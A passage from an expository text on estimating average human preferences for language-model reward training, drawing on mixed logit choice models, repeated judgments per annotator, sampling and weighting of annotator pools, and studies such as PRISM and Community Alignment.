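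An error of 41° is still large. If responses differed equally in all directions, it would imply disagreement on 23% of pairs (41/180), so much of the error must lie in directions in which responses seldom differ. Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to differences in taste. Multiplying the variance of tastes by 12 increased the advantage in angle only from 22° to 25°, although it doubled the advantage in disagreement from 3.4 to 7 points. A run with identical personas would help settle this. The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports more accurate predictions on real human-feedback datasets, but nobody can use such data to check whether a method recovers average utility, because the annotators' utilities are unknown.

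The symmetry assumption fails when a small minority objects strongly. In the 70/30 example, 70% of people are 1.2 above the average and 30% are 2.8 below it. The new style wins 52.6% of comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks it higher, as the pooled reward does. Similarly, a joke that 95% of readers enjoy slightly (a gain of 0.2) and 5% find deeply hurtful (a loss of 10) has an average utility of −0.31. An answer with the joke still wins 52.2% of comparisons against one without it, so both methods would keep the joke.

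### Estimating the whole distribution of tastes

The warning against ignoring taste heterogeneity also applies to annotation, because the bias comes from averaging a curved function over people with different tastes, whatever they are choosing between. Economists usually correct this by estimating the whole distribution of tastes, for example with a mixed logit, and then taking its mean. This is often impractical for annotation. If tastes are normally distributed and correlated, the six attributes of the New Zealand roads require 21 variances and covariances, while the 2,880 learned features in the persona study would require more than four million. Estimating those would normally take several judgments from each identified person.

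A latent class model, which sorts annotators into types and fits a reward to each type, needs fewer parameters. Aouad and colleagues fitted such models to simulated annotators and averaged the rewards across types. The average was a better estimate than the pooled reward when they used two types, but three or five types gave worse estimates than two. The sign estimator was more accurate than all of these, and it did not use information about which annotator made each judgment.

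If a developer already knows the types, there is an exact method. Shirali and colleagues have one annotator of each type judge the same pair and keep only the unanimous panels. Under the logit, the odds of a unanimous vote for B rather than A are the product of the individual odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } B)}{P(\text{all choose } A)} = \prod_u e^{g_u} = e^{\sum_u g_u},$$

where $g_u$ is the utility gap for type $u$. The exponent is the average gap times the number of annotators, so unanimous votes reveal the average. In the 70/30 example, take panels of ten, with seven people who gain and three who lose. The exponent is $7 - 9 = -2$, so only 12% of unanimous panels choose the new style, which is the right verdict. But only about one panel in 10,000 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, any method of this kind that fits the language model directly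 and recovers the average must throw away every panel that disagrees.

They suggest fitting a separate reward to each type, averaging the rewards, and relabelling the comparisons with the result. This uses all the judgments but needs enough from every type. It also lets the developer choose the weights, so a small group with a strong objection can count for more than its share of the judgments.

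## How many judgments each person gives

To average people's rewards, a developer first has to learn something about each person or type of person. This usually requires several judgments known to come from the same person, which is called panel structure. Choice experiments nearly always have this structure, but preference annotation often lacks it.

### What a second answer reveals

In the earlier example, half of the city's commuters are hurried and half are thrifty. Both groups weigh a euro at −0.5, but the hurried weigh a minute at −0.2 and the thrifty at −0.05. Overall, 57.5% choose the car in task 1 and 68% in task 2.

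Now imagine a uniform city in which everyone weighs a minute at −0.045 and a euro at −0.15. It produces the same two percentages. If each commuter answers only one of these tasks, no amount of data can tell the cities apart, although everyone in the uniform city would pay 30 cents to save a minute, while in the mixed city half would pay 40 cents and half only 10. The cities do differ when each commuter answers both tasks:

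| Choice in task 1, then task 2 | Mixed city | Uniform city |
|---|---|---|
| Car, car | 48% | 39% |
| Car, bus | 9% | 18% |
| Bus, car | 20% | 29% |
| Bus, bus | 23% | 14% |

In the mixed city, 71% of commuters make the same choice twice, compared with 53% in the uniform city. A hundred commuters would usually be enough to see the difference.

A third task could also distinguish the cities, even with one answer per person. In task 3, 11% of people in the mixed city would take the car, compared with 35% in the uniform city. But this evidence depends on the logistic curve being right. The correlation between one person's answers doesn't depend on that assumption, because people with identical tastes would give uncorrelated answers under any curve.

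To use this correlation, a mixed logit computes the probability of each person's whole sequence of choices. If person $n$ picks option $i_t$ in task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, then

$$P_n = \int \left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{e^{\beta^{\top}x_{n i_t t}}}{\sum_j e^{\beta^{\top}x_{njt}}}\right] f(\beta)\, d\beta .$$

The product is inside the integral, so the same draw of tastes applies to all of a person's choices. Without respondent IDs, the researcher has to average over the population separately for each task, as if a different commuter answered each one. In the mixed city, keeping the product inside the integral gives the correct 48% for two car trips, while averaging separately gives 39%.

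### Refrigerators and electricity suppliers

*Mixed Logit With Repeated Choices* (Revelt and Train, 1998) applied this model to households' choices of appliances when their electricity company offered rebates or loans for efficient ones. *Incentives for Appliance Efficiency in a Competitive Energy Environment*, also by Revelt and Train, describes a survey in which 401 customers of Southern California Edison made 6,081 choices. Each customer chose between two refrigerators 12 times and among three refrigerators up to four times.

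On average, customers would pay $2.46 more for a refrigerator that saved a dollar a year in electricity, with a standard deviation of $1.81 across customers. Apart from the money it saved, a rebate had almost no effect on average (a coefficient of 0.02), but the standard deviation across customers was 1.30, so a model with one coefficient for everyone would have made customers look indifferent. Revelt and Train suggest that some customers took a rebate as proof that the company believed its own claims about savings, and others as a sign that the refrigerator couldn't sell on its merits.

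The same model can estimate each respondent's own tastes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of tastes $\beta$ after a person's choices $y_n$ is

$$h(\beta \mid y_n) = \frac{P(y_n \mid \beta)\, f(\beta)}{P(y_n)} .$$

Before a commuter in the mixed city answers any tasks, the chance that they are hurried is 50%. It rises to 77% if they choose the car in task 1, and to 89% if they choose it again in task 2.

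Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, simulated how quickly such estimates improve. They drew two of each customer's tastes from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and gave the method the true distributions:

| Choices per person | Average error in a person's estimated taste |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.35 |
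| 50 | 0.25 |

They also tested the method on 361 people who had each chosen among four electricity suppliers 8 to 12 times. Using the distribution of tastes alone, the model assigned an average probability of 0.35 to the supplier that a person chose in the last task. Adding that person's earlier choices raised this to 0.50. The prediction improved for 260 people and got worse for the other 101, perhaps partly because the last task sometimes involved a trade-off that the earlier ones hadn't tested.

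The model assumes that a person's tastes stay the same, which is reasonable for a survey completed in one sitting. But annotators who work for weeks may change their standards as they gain experience or as the developer revises the instructions.

### Judgments per person in real datasets

In each of these datasets, researchers can tell which judgments came from the same person:

| Data | People | Judgments | Average per person | Attributes or features |
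|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish routes | 2,197 | 17,020 | 8 | 2 |
| New Zealand roads | 274 | 4,384 | 16 | 6 |
| Californian refrigerators | 401 | 6,081 | 15 | 7 |
| PRISM | 1,391 | 26,876 | 19 | Hundreds or thousands |
| Community Alignment | 3,196 | 233,319 | 73 | Hundreds or thousands |

The PRISM figures cover the judgments that *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used to train a reward model. PRISM and Community Alignment have more judgments per person than the choice experiments, but a reward model weighs far more features.

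Anthropic's dataset isn't in the table because it doesn't identify its annotators. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the published totals work out at roughly 19 to 31 judgments per annotator.

Public voting produces much shorter sequences. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Arena has grown since then, so this figure describes its early days. Even frequent voters usually ask a new question each time, so two of their votes rarely concern the same choice.

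### What anonymous judgments can't show

Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous judgments can't in general show which of two responses has the higher average utility, whatever continuous curve links utility to choices. In the earlier 70/30 example, the new style of answer won 52.6% of comparisons although it lowered average utility by 0.2. It would have won the same share if it had instead raised everyone's utility by 0.10.

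The proof requires only two types of people and allows any relationship between their utilities. The sign estimator avoids the result by assuming symmetric tastes.

Shirali and colleagues also show how to use pairs of judgments by the same person. If $\bar g$ is the average utility gap and $V$ is its variance across people, the share who choose the new style is approximately

$$\sigma(\bar g) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar g)\,V .$$

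Ordinary direct preference optimisation has only the first term. The second term corrects for differences between people, but Shirali and colleagues prove that the standard kinds of estimator can't find $V$ from anonymous data. They estimate $V$ with a second model, trained to predict two judgments by the same annotator. The two judgments can be about different prompts, so nobody has to answer the same question twice.

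In a simulation with three types of people, where prompts and responses were just numbers from 1 to 40, direct preference optimisation favored the responses with the highest average utility only with the correction. The correction doesn't fix every error. Because $\sigma''(0) = 0$, it vanishes when the average gap is zero and is weak when the gap is close to zero. In the 70/30 example, the corrected estimate of the gap is about +0.17, which still has the wrong sign.

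Another solution is to show people more responses at once. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Chidambaram and colleagues that comparisons of three responses can identify hidden groups of annotators, which comparisons of two can't do in general.

Suppose half of annotators give length a weight of 2 and half give it −2. For any pair of responses, the two groups' probabilities of choosing the longer one add up to 100%, so the overall share is always 50%. If the data don't record who made each choice, annotators therefore look indifferent to length, whatever pairs they are shown. If they instead choose among three responses, each one unit longer than the last, the longest and shortest each get 44% of the choices and the middle one gets 12%. Indifferent annotators would choose each a third of the time.

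The paired comparisons rule out the possibility that everyone dislikes the medium response, which this result alone cannot do. If everyone disliked it, it would also lose when paired with either of the others, and it doesn't. A choice among three helps because, like a small panel, it gives more than one comparison from the same person. Someone who picks the long response has compared it with both of the others.

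### Fewer judgments than features

Even when judgments are linked to people, there may be too few from each person. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) studies a model in which each person has an ideal response $u$ and prefers whichever response is closer to it. A response is a list $z$ of $D$ features. Each person has a different ideal, but everyone measures distance with the same matrix $M$, which determines how much each feature matters.

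To make the problem easier, suppose people report exactly how much further one response is from their ideal than the other. The difference in squared distance between responses $z$ and $z'$ is

$$z^{\top}Mz - z'^{\top}Mz' + v^{\top}(z - z'), \qquad v = -2Mu .$$

A wrong matrix $M'$ fits a person's reports if some new $v$ solves one linear equation per comparison. Since $v$ has $D$ components, such a $v$ always exists if the person made at most $D$ comparisons and these differ in independent directions. The same argument applies to each person separately, so even infinitely many people who make $D$ comparisons each reveal nothing about $M$.

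PRISM, with 19 judgments per person, is therefore far below the threshold for a model with 768 features. But the theorem allows people's ideals to follow any pattern. A mixed logit assumes a distribution of tastes, such as the normal, which lets a researcher learn from many people who each answer a few questions. The accuracy of the result then depends on how well the assumed distribution matches people's actual tastes.

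The theorem also has an exception for responses that differ in only a few ways. If the answers to one kind of question vary in only three dimensions, people who each make more than three comparisons among them can reveal how much those dimensions matter. Other people can compare answers to other kinds of question, and the researcher can combine the results if the kinds of question together cover enough of the feature space.

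### Repeating the same comparison

Aiyer and Shao ask how many times each person must repeat a comparison for a developer to be able to rank models by average utility. They allow any number of people and any distribution of tastes, but assume that everyone's choices follow a logit model with the same known scale.

Their main idea is easiest to see when the scale is 1. If a person chooses the new style with probability $p$, their utility gap is

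$$g = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k} .$$

Here $p^k$ is the probability that the person picks the new style $k$ times in a row, which a developer can estimate by asking $k$ times. By asking each person $R$ times, the developer can estimate the first $R$ terms and average them over people. In the 70/30 example, the true average gap is −0.20. The estimate is +0.05 with one answer per person, first becomes negative with eight (−0.01), and is −0.13 with twenty.

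One of their methods needs only the number of times $W$ that each person chose the new style. It gives that person the score

$$\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1W\right) - \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{R-W}\right),$$

where an empty sum counts as zero. The average of these scores equals the first $R$ terms of the series. By contrast, if the developer estimates each person's utility gap in the usual way, limits it to the possible range and averages the results, the number of repeats needed can grow with the inverse square of the gap in average utility.

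For the better methods, the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of the inverse gap. Aiyer and Shao also proved that no method can improve on this rate. With $R$ repeats, the probability of any pattern of answers is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $R$, so the data determine only the first $R$ moments of $p$ across people (its mean, its mean square and so on). Two populations can have the same first $R$ moments but average utility gaps of opposite sign. The 70/30 population and the one in which everyone gains 0.10 are an example for $R = 1$.

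The number of repeats needed grows logarithmically as the gap shrinks, at a rate that depends heavily on the scale. By the paper's bound on the remaining error, halving the gap adds about two repeats when the scale is 1. When the scale is 4.6, as in the earlier example of distortion, the bound implies up to about 70 more, although the lower bound on what any method needs rises by only three or four. People with strong preferences nearly always give the same answer, so it takes many repeats to tell a strong preference from an even stronger one.

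A randomised version needs fewer comparisons on average because it asks most people once or twice and only a few people many times. It gives the rare long sequences extra weight. In simulations, it used an average of between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task. The simulations included voters based on Arena data, but the method wasn't tested on real annotators, who might remember their earlier answers.

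Choice experiments seldom need to ask a person the same question twice. The commuter's ten tasks have different times and fares, but the analyst uses all ten answers to estimate the same two coefficients. A language-model developer can also learn from a person's answers to different questions, but only by assuming something about how that person's tastes carry over from one question to another.

### Longer rankings

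*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of annotators in rankings of several responses. It fits a separate ranking model to each group. Each model extends the logit by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on.

Two equal groups of annotators might rank four responses A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C. If each annotator ranked only three of the responses, the data would be exactly the same as from two equal groups with the rankings A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Only complete rankings of all four responses can distinguish these cases. In general, rankings of $m$ responses can't identify $k$ groups if $m \le 2k-1$, so rankings of pairs can't identify even two groups.

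This need not conflict with the finding that comparisons of three responses are enough, because the theorem allows each group's scores for different responses to be unrelated. If scores depend on shared features such as length, comparisons of other responses provide more information about the same groups.

In experiments with simulated criteria, Li and colleagues found that a model trained on pairs did no better than chance at identifying three or four groups, while one trained on longer rankings recovered them. Real rankings are often too short, so *MoPLEx* extends them by having a language model write extra responses and placing these below everything the annotator ranked.

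The method fills in the missing judgments by assuming that every annotator would dislike the extra responses. This assumption matched a scoring model's results for just over 81% of those responses. But the extra responses go at the bottom of the ranking whatever the annotator thinks, so their positions can't add information about that person. If two sets of groups would produce identical original rankings, adding the same responses to the bottom won't distinguish them.

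Li and colleagues also prove that the extended rankings can identify the groups, but the proof applies when annotators could have placed the extra responses anywhere. *MoPLEx* still improved grouping accuracy by an average of 43.7% over its baselines on two datasets, so the assumption may help with training. To learn more about the annotators, a developer would have to ask them to rank the extra responses.

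### Shrinking each rater towards the group

Raj's method, *PEBS*, is for people who score responses from 0 to 100. Some people are generous and others strict, and some use the whole scale while others stay near the middle. *PEBS* gives each rater $j$ a straight line that converts the reward model's score $r$ into that rater's own:

$$s_j = a_j r + b_j .$$

A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls its slope towards the population average. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

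$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v_j},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of slopes between raters and $v_j$ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. The intercept works in the same way.

For example, suppose the average slope is 1, $\tau^2$ is 0.25, and a rater has an estimated slope of 2 with a sampling variance of 0.75. The weight is 0.25, so the method uses a slope of 1.25. With nine times as many ratings, the weight would be 0.75 and the slope 1.75. Revelt and Train's estimates of individual tastes also move away from the population average as people answer more questions.

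Raj tested *PEBS* on 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six ratings each:

| Method | Typical error on new ratings (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.7 |
| Separate lines, shrunk towards the average | 23.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting a separate line for each person, and shrinkage adds a little more. Part of the improvement appears even when Raj scrambles the reward model's scores, because the method can still estimate who gives high ratings. Six traits, including age, education and political orientation, explained almost none of the differences between raters, so a demographic questionnaire couldn't replace the repeated ratings.

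The method assumes that everyone shares one reward and differs only in how they use the scale. A straight line with a positive slope never changes which of two responses scores higher, and the method's accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%. The method can therefore help interpret ratings, but it can't show that one person likes long answers and another likes short ones.

### A few shared dimensions of taste

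Low-rank models allow such disagreements but assume that they follow a few common patterns. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) arranges preferences in a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. If the table has low rank, every row is a combination of the same few patterns, so judgments from people with similar tastes help estimate a person's preferences, which would otherwise have to be learned separately. With 1,000 people and 1,000 items, a table of rank 5 can be described with about 10,000 numbers instead of a million.

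In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026), each named attribute keeps its own weight, and the low-rank part covers only what the attributes leave out. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also assumes a few hidden features, but lets each person respond to them in any way. Someone can then prefer medium-length answers to both short and long ones, which a single weight on length doesn't allow.

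These models learn a set of hidden features for each item, which works when many people judge the same books or films. Most language-model responses appear only once or twice, so the features have to come from the text. A low-rank reward model could give person $n$ the reward

$$r_n(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) + \lambda_n^{\top} W \phi(x,y),$$

where $\bar r$ is a common reward, $W$ is a matrix that turns the learned features $\phi$ into a few dimensions, and $\lambda_n$ says how much this person cares about each. With three dimensions and 768 features, the developer would estimate the 2,304 entries of $W$ from everyone's judgments, but only three numbers for each person. PRISM's 19 judgments per person might then be enough for a rough estimate.

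Models with few dimensions make up for the missing judgments by assuming that people disagree in the same few ways. If a small group strongly objects to something that hardly anyone else cares about, a model with three dimensions will probably fit more common disagreements and treat the group's objection as noise. Adding dimensions would help, but each person would then have to give more judgments.

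More judgments per person also mean fewer people for the same money. Suppose a developer can pay for $B$ judgments and collects $T$ from each person. If a taste has variance $\tau^2$ across people and one judgment measures it with error variance $s^2$, the population average has a sampling variance of

$$\frac{\tau^2 T + s^2}{B} .$$

With $\tau^2 = 1$ and $s^2 = 10$, collecting 200 judgments from each person instead of 20 makes this variance seven times as large. So once each person has given enough judgments for the chosen model, a developer who wants the population average should spend the rest of the budget on more people.

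## Who answers: samples of a population and hired annotators

Adding respondents improves an estimate of a population's average only if they come from that population. A mixed logit produces a distribution of tastes no matter who answers the questions. That distribution might describe New Zealand's long-distance drivers or people who do paid surveys online, and the researcher can't tell which from the model, only from how people came to take part.

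### Target population, frame and sample

The target population is the group whose preferences the researcher wants to know. In the commuter survey, it is everyone who travels to work in the city. The sampling frame is the list from which the researcher picks people, such as a register of addresses. In a probability sample, every member of the target population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If person $n$ has chance $\pi_n$ and gives answer $y_n$, the researcher can estimate the average over a population of $N$ people as

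$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_n}{\pi_n}.$$

Someone with a one in 1,000 chance of selection therefore counts for 1,000 people. If everyone who is selected responds, this estimate is right on average, whatever people's tastes are. A convenience sample consists of people who are easy to reach, such as visitors to a website. Nobody knows their chances of selection, $\pi_n$, so we can't use the formula.

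Johnston and colleagues (2017), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, recommend drawing people at random from a known sampling frame that matches the target population. They define that population as everyone whose welfare the change would affect, and acknowledge that its boundaries are usually uncertain. They also warn against relying only on response rates and demographic data to rule out nonresponse bias.

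For a language model, the target population could be its current users, the people who would use it if it suited them better, or everyone its answers affect, including patients whose doctors consult it. The developer has an unusually good sampling frame for current users, its list of accounts, so it could pick accounts at random and invite their owners to compare responses. If it picked conversations at random instead, someone who starts 50 a day would be 50 times as likely to be chosen as someone who starts one.

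### Choice experiments with volunteers

Many choice experiments also use convenience samples, which narrows the contrast with annotation. Watson, Porteous and colleagues (2019) report in *Mode and Frame Matter* that from 2000 to 2012 about half of choice experiments on health care were done by mail and only 6% online. Since 2013, more than half have been online. According to Johnston and colleagues, most internet surveys use opt-in panels, whose members volunteered, usually on the web. The panel company can use quotas to match respondents to the census on age or gender, but the result still isn't a probability sample.

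Watson and colleagues ran the same choice experiment on four samples of at least 1,000 people each to see how much the sample matters. In each of eight tasks, respondents chose between going to one of two pharmacies for a cold and doing nothing about it. Interviewers visited one sample at home, another received the survey by mail at randomly selected addresses, and the other two came from two British panels.

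| | Interviews | Mail | Ipsos MORI panel | ResearchNow panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response or participation rate | 27% | 17% | 12% | 4% |
| Cost per respondent | £37.50 | £18.20 | £8.20 | £2.50 |
| Would pay to understand their symptoms better | £12.46 | £16.87 | £8.07 | £10.27 |
| Would pay for a pharmacist instead of an untrained assistant | £8.64 | £11.85 | £5.84 | £9.03 |
| Said they ignored the price | 8.4% | 9.9% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

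Averaged over the attributes, the mail respondents' values were 1.8 times those of one panel and 1.5 times those of the other. The gap doesn't show that the panels were wrong, because only 17% of the mail sample replied, and those who did differed from the British population on all nine characteristics that Watson and colleagues checked, including age, education and income. The panels matched the population on one or two of the nine. People who ignore the price will seem willing to pay more, so the last row of the table may also explain part of the gap. The mail respondents also filled in a paper form while the panels used a screen, so the study can't separate the effect of the sample from that of the format.

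Two American studies avoid that problem because everyone answered online. Sandstrom (2022), in *Comparing Water Quality Valuation Across Probability and Non-Probability Samples*, asked people in Michigan to vote on a plan that would improve rivers and lakes in return for a one-time tax of $65 to $965. One sample came from letters to random addresses (2,016 people). The others came from the survey company Qualtrics (2,986) and from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks (1,069). The survey described water quality with four scores from 0 to 100. A one-point increase in all four scores was worth $45 to the address sample, $65 to the MTurk workers and $35 to the Qualtrics panel, based on the sum of Sandstrom's estimates for each score. For every size of improvement tested, the total value was significantly higher on MTurk than in the address sample.

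The MTurk workers were much younger (91% were under 55, compared with 50% of the address sample), but adding demographic traits to the model didn't change the general pattern. The samples also had similar opinions, and the panels' average scores differed from the address sample's by more than ten points on only three of 29 attitude questions. A developer who checked that its annotators hold typical opinions could therefore still get untypical valuations from them.

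*Cleaning Matters! Lessons Learned from Comparing Response Behaviors and Willingness to Pay* (Hadziomerspahic, Kolstoe and Dundas, 2025) compares an address sample with a Qualtrics panel in Oregon, using a survey about a plan to keep beaches wide enough for safe recreation. It flags 30% of responses from the address sample and 51% from the panel as doubtful, including bot, duplicate and rushed responses. It also adjusts for people who ignored an attribute or were unsure of their vote.

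After these corrections, people in both samples would pay about $5 a year to prevent each 1% loss of safe beach hours. The gap between the samples in the total value of a plan that prevented a 10% loss fell from about $201 to $25. But the corrections also revealed a difference over sea walls. The panel would pay $90 a year to let more owners of seafront property build them, while the address sample's value was indistinguishable from zero, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Cleaning also changes which population the estimates describe, as it does when a developer removes inconsistent annotators. With half the panel removed, the estimates describe the kind of panel member who passes the checks.

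The effect of the sample isn't always large, and its direction varies. Johnston and colleagues cite a review of 17 studies that found only minor differences in value between internet surveys and other formats. The British panels gave lower values than the mail sample, while the MTurk workers gave higher values than the address sample. No standard correction would therefore work for every survey, and there is no reason to expect one for annotation.

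### Annotators who apply a standard

A commuter in a choice experiment reports what they would choose, while an annotator often judges which response better meets the developer's instructions. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference instructions, for example, annotators should mark down code that lacks comments even if they find comments tiresome. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) notes that human feedback often relies on a technology company's narrow specification of a good response. Zhang and colleagues, describing Community Alignment, likewise say that "preference" data often come from people following an external rubric.

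Such judgments can hide differences in taste. Suppose annotator $n$ personally gives length a weight of $\beta_n$, the guidelines imply a weight of $\gamma$, and everyone follows the guidelines to the same degree $\lambda$, between 0 and 1. The weight in their judgments is then

$$(1-\lambda)\beta_n + \lambda\gamma,$$

and its variance across annotators is $(1-\lambda)^2\operatorname{Var}(\beta_n)$. With $\lambda = 0.8$, only 4% of the variance in taste remains. Annotators may still disagree because they read the guidelines differently, but a taste distribution fitted to that disagreement would describe interpretations of a document. Drawing the annotators at random from the public wouldn't solve this, because the developer would then learn how the public interprets the document.

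Screening can also remove differences among annotators. A developer might test applicants on five pairs and hire those who agree with its own researchers on at least four. If half the applicants share the researchers' taste and agree with them 80% of the time, and the other half have the opposite taste and agree 20% of the time, about 74% of the first group and 0.7% of the second will pass. More than 99% of the people hired will then share the researchers' taste. This is a sensible way to hire if the test pairs have right answers, as in arithmetic, but if they differ in tone or length, the developer will mostly have hired people who repeat its researchers' preferences.

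### How PRISM and Community Alignment found people

Both of these datasets ask for personal opinions. PRISM gives no guidelines on what makes a response good, and the instructions for Community Alignment tell annotators not to consider what the company or others might value. The two projects recruited people in different ways:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People, by each paper's count | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
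| Recruited through | Prolific, a website for paid studies | A data-labelling company |
| Pay per hour | £9 | $28–90, depending on country and education |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Balanced subset | 473 people in the US and UK | 2,215 people in all five countries |
| Balanced on | Age, gender and ethnicity | Age, gender and ethnicity |

For the US and the UK, Kirk and colleagues asked Prolific for samples matched to simplified census figures. The samples still differed somewhat from recent census data, and the researchers corrected part of the difference afterwards. In other countries they ran 33 studies, one for each country, with quotas that gave each region of the world a similar number of people. This adds variety, but the combined dataset isn't representative of the world's population, and Kirk and colleagues say it still leans towards white, Western and educated people.

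The matched samples, sometimes called "census-representative", match the census on three traits, but everyone in them had already signed up to do online tasks in English. Zhang and colleagues avoid the word "representative" for the balanced parts of Community Alignment and reserve it for their separate survey of 15,000 people, which also matched each country's population on education and region.

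Even when the annotators are a balanced sample, some can contribute far more judgments than others. The median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations, but one completed 249. If a reward model is trained with equal weight on every judgment, that annotator has nearly ten times the influence of the median one, assuming similar numbers of comparisons per conversation. To count each person equally, the developer can divide each judgment's weight by the number of judgments its annotator gave.

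### When a different group chooses the model

Kirk and colleagues used the US and UK samples to test how much it matters who is asked. In each simulation, they had a small panel pick its favorite of the 21 language models in PRISM by average rating, then calculated how well that model suited the wider sample. They varied the panel size from 10 to 100 people, and also tried panels of 100 made up only of men, only of white people, or only of people aged 45 and over.

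Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less on average. Panels drawn from one group also tended to choose worse models for people outside that group. In the US, all-male panels did worse for the whole population than mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels appeared to do better than mixed ones for the whole population, but worse for people who weren't white.

Better sampling couldn't satisfy everyone. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when shown with three others picked at random. That is well above the 25% expected if people chose at random, but most people still preferred one of the other three.

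The panels chose among existing models, so the study doesn't show what happens when different groups supply the training data. There is less evidence on that. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* (Ali and colleagues), which found that the annotators' demographic make-up can change how a trained model behaves.

*MixDPO* offers indirect evidence from a small Llama model trained with ordinary direct preference optimisation. For each judgment by a real annotator, the researchers measured how much more probable the model made the chosen response than the rejected one. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, this margin tended to be smaller for education levels with few annotators. Those groups contributed little to the average over all judgments, so the average hid the difference. The poor fit could be due to too few judgments, harder prompts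 or less predictable choices, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

### What weighting can and can't correct

If the annotators have the wrong mix of groups, a developer can give some of them more weight. Suppose 80% of a pool belongs to group A, of whom 60% prefer concise answers, and 20% belongs to group B, of whom 30% do. In the pool as a whole, the share who prefer concise answers is

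$$0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 54\%.$$

But the target population is half A and half B. The developer therefore gives each person in A a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and each person in B a weight of $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, and the share becomes

$$0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 30\% = 45\%.$$

The majority now prefers longer answers. When training a reward model, the developer would multiply the penalty for each person's judgments by the same weights.

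Weighting makes the estimate less precise because the result then depends heavily on a few people. The effective sample size is roughly the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 1,000 annotators whose weights sum to 1,000 and whose squared weights sum to 1,562.5, it is $1{,}000^2/1{,}562.5 = 640$, so the weighted pool is about as informative as 640 people drawn in the right proportions.

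The calculation also assumes that annotators in group B have the same tastes as everyone else in group B. Suppose that only 10% of the group would take annotation work. They may read quickly and enjoy detail, so 30% of them prefer concise answers, compared with 50% of the rest. The true share in group B is then $0.1 \times 30\% + 0.9 \times 50\% = 48\%$. If the annotators in group A are typical of their group, the share in the target population is

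$$0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 48\% = 54\%.$$

The unweighted figure was correct by chance, and weighting moved it nine points away from the true value. Hiring more annotators from group B would not correct this error, because they would come from the same 10%.

The size of the error within a group has a simple formula. Let $R$ be 1 for people who would take annotation work and 0 for everyone else, and let $y$ be 1 for people who prefer concise answers. Then

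$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid R=1] - \mathbb{E}[y] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,y)}{\mathbb{E}[R]} .$$

In group B, the covariance is $0.03 - 0.1 \times 0.48 = -0.018$. Dividing by 0.1 gives −18 points, the difference between 30% and 48%. Weighting by group works when this covariance is zero in every group. Splitting people into finer groups may bring it closer to zero, but only if the added traits explain why some people both take the work and like detail.

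Survey evidence is similarly mixed. Penn, Petrolia and Fannin (2023), in *Hypothetical bias mitigation in representative and convenience samples*, asked Gulf of Mexico residents what they would pay for information about beach conditions. Weighting brought the average values in the representative and convenience samples close together, but different characteristics explained people's answers in each. An average can therefore look right while the model behind it is wrong, so a developer who relies on that model could mispredict what particular groups prefer. Sandstrom reviewed earlier studies and found that adjustments generally reduced bias without eliminating it, and sometimes had no effect.

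To check the assumption about group B, a developer needs answers from people who don't take annotation work. It could invite a probability sample to judge some of the same pairs as the annotators. With 400 answers from group B, the margin of error would be about five points, enough to distinguish 30% from 48%. However, people who avoid annotation work may also ignore the invitation. Only about 10% of the Oregon households answered. In the Michigan survey, which put a dollar in the first letter and later offered $20, 23% answered.

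### When experts should answer instead

Arguably, a developer often doesn't want typical opinions. Three pharmacists are more useful than a thousand members of the public for judging whether two drugs interact. Suppose each pharmacist is right 90% of the time, each layperson is right 45% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of the pharmacists is then right 97% of the time, while a majority of the laypeople is almost certainly wrong. A larger or more representative sample of the public would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

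The reply is correct for questions with one right answer that experts can recognise. It is also a good defence of written guidelines, which can put accuracy before charm. But the reply doesn't apply to every question that looks factual. Chua and colleagues give the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which then included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. An expert can confirm both dates, but which one to give first may depend on which part of the country the user comes from.

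Chua and colleagues also had 20 Malaysians judge three responses to each of 107 prompts on local topics. Three people judged each prompt, and they could accept as many of the responses as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three judges. This is weaker evidence of shared local viewpoints than it sounds, because participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have produced a figure of about 80%. But participants accepted nearly two of the three responses on average, which a forced choice would not have shown.

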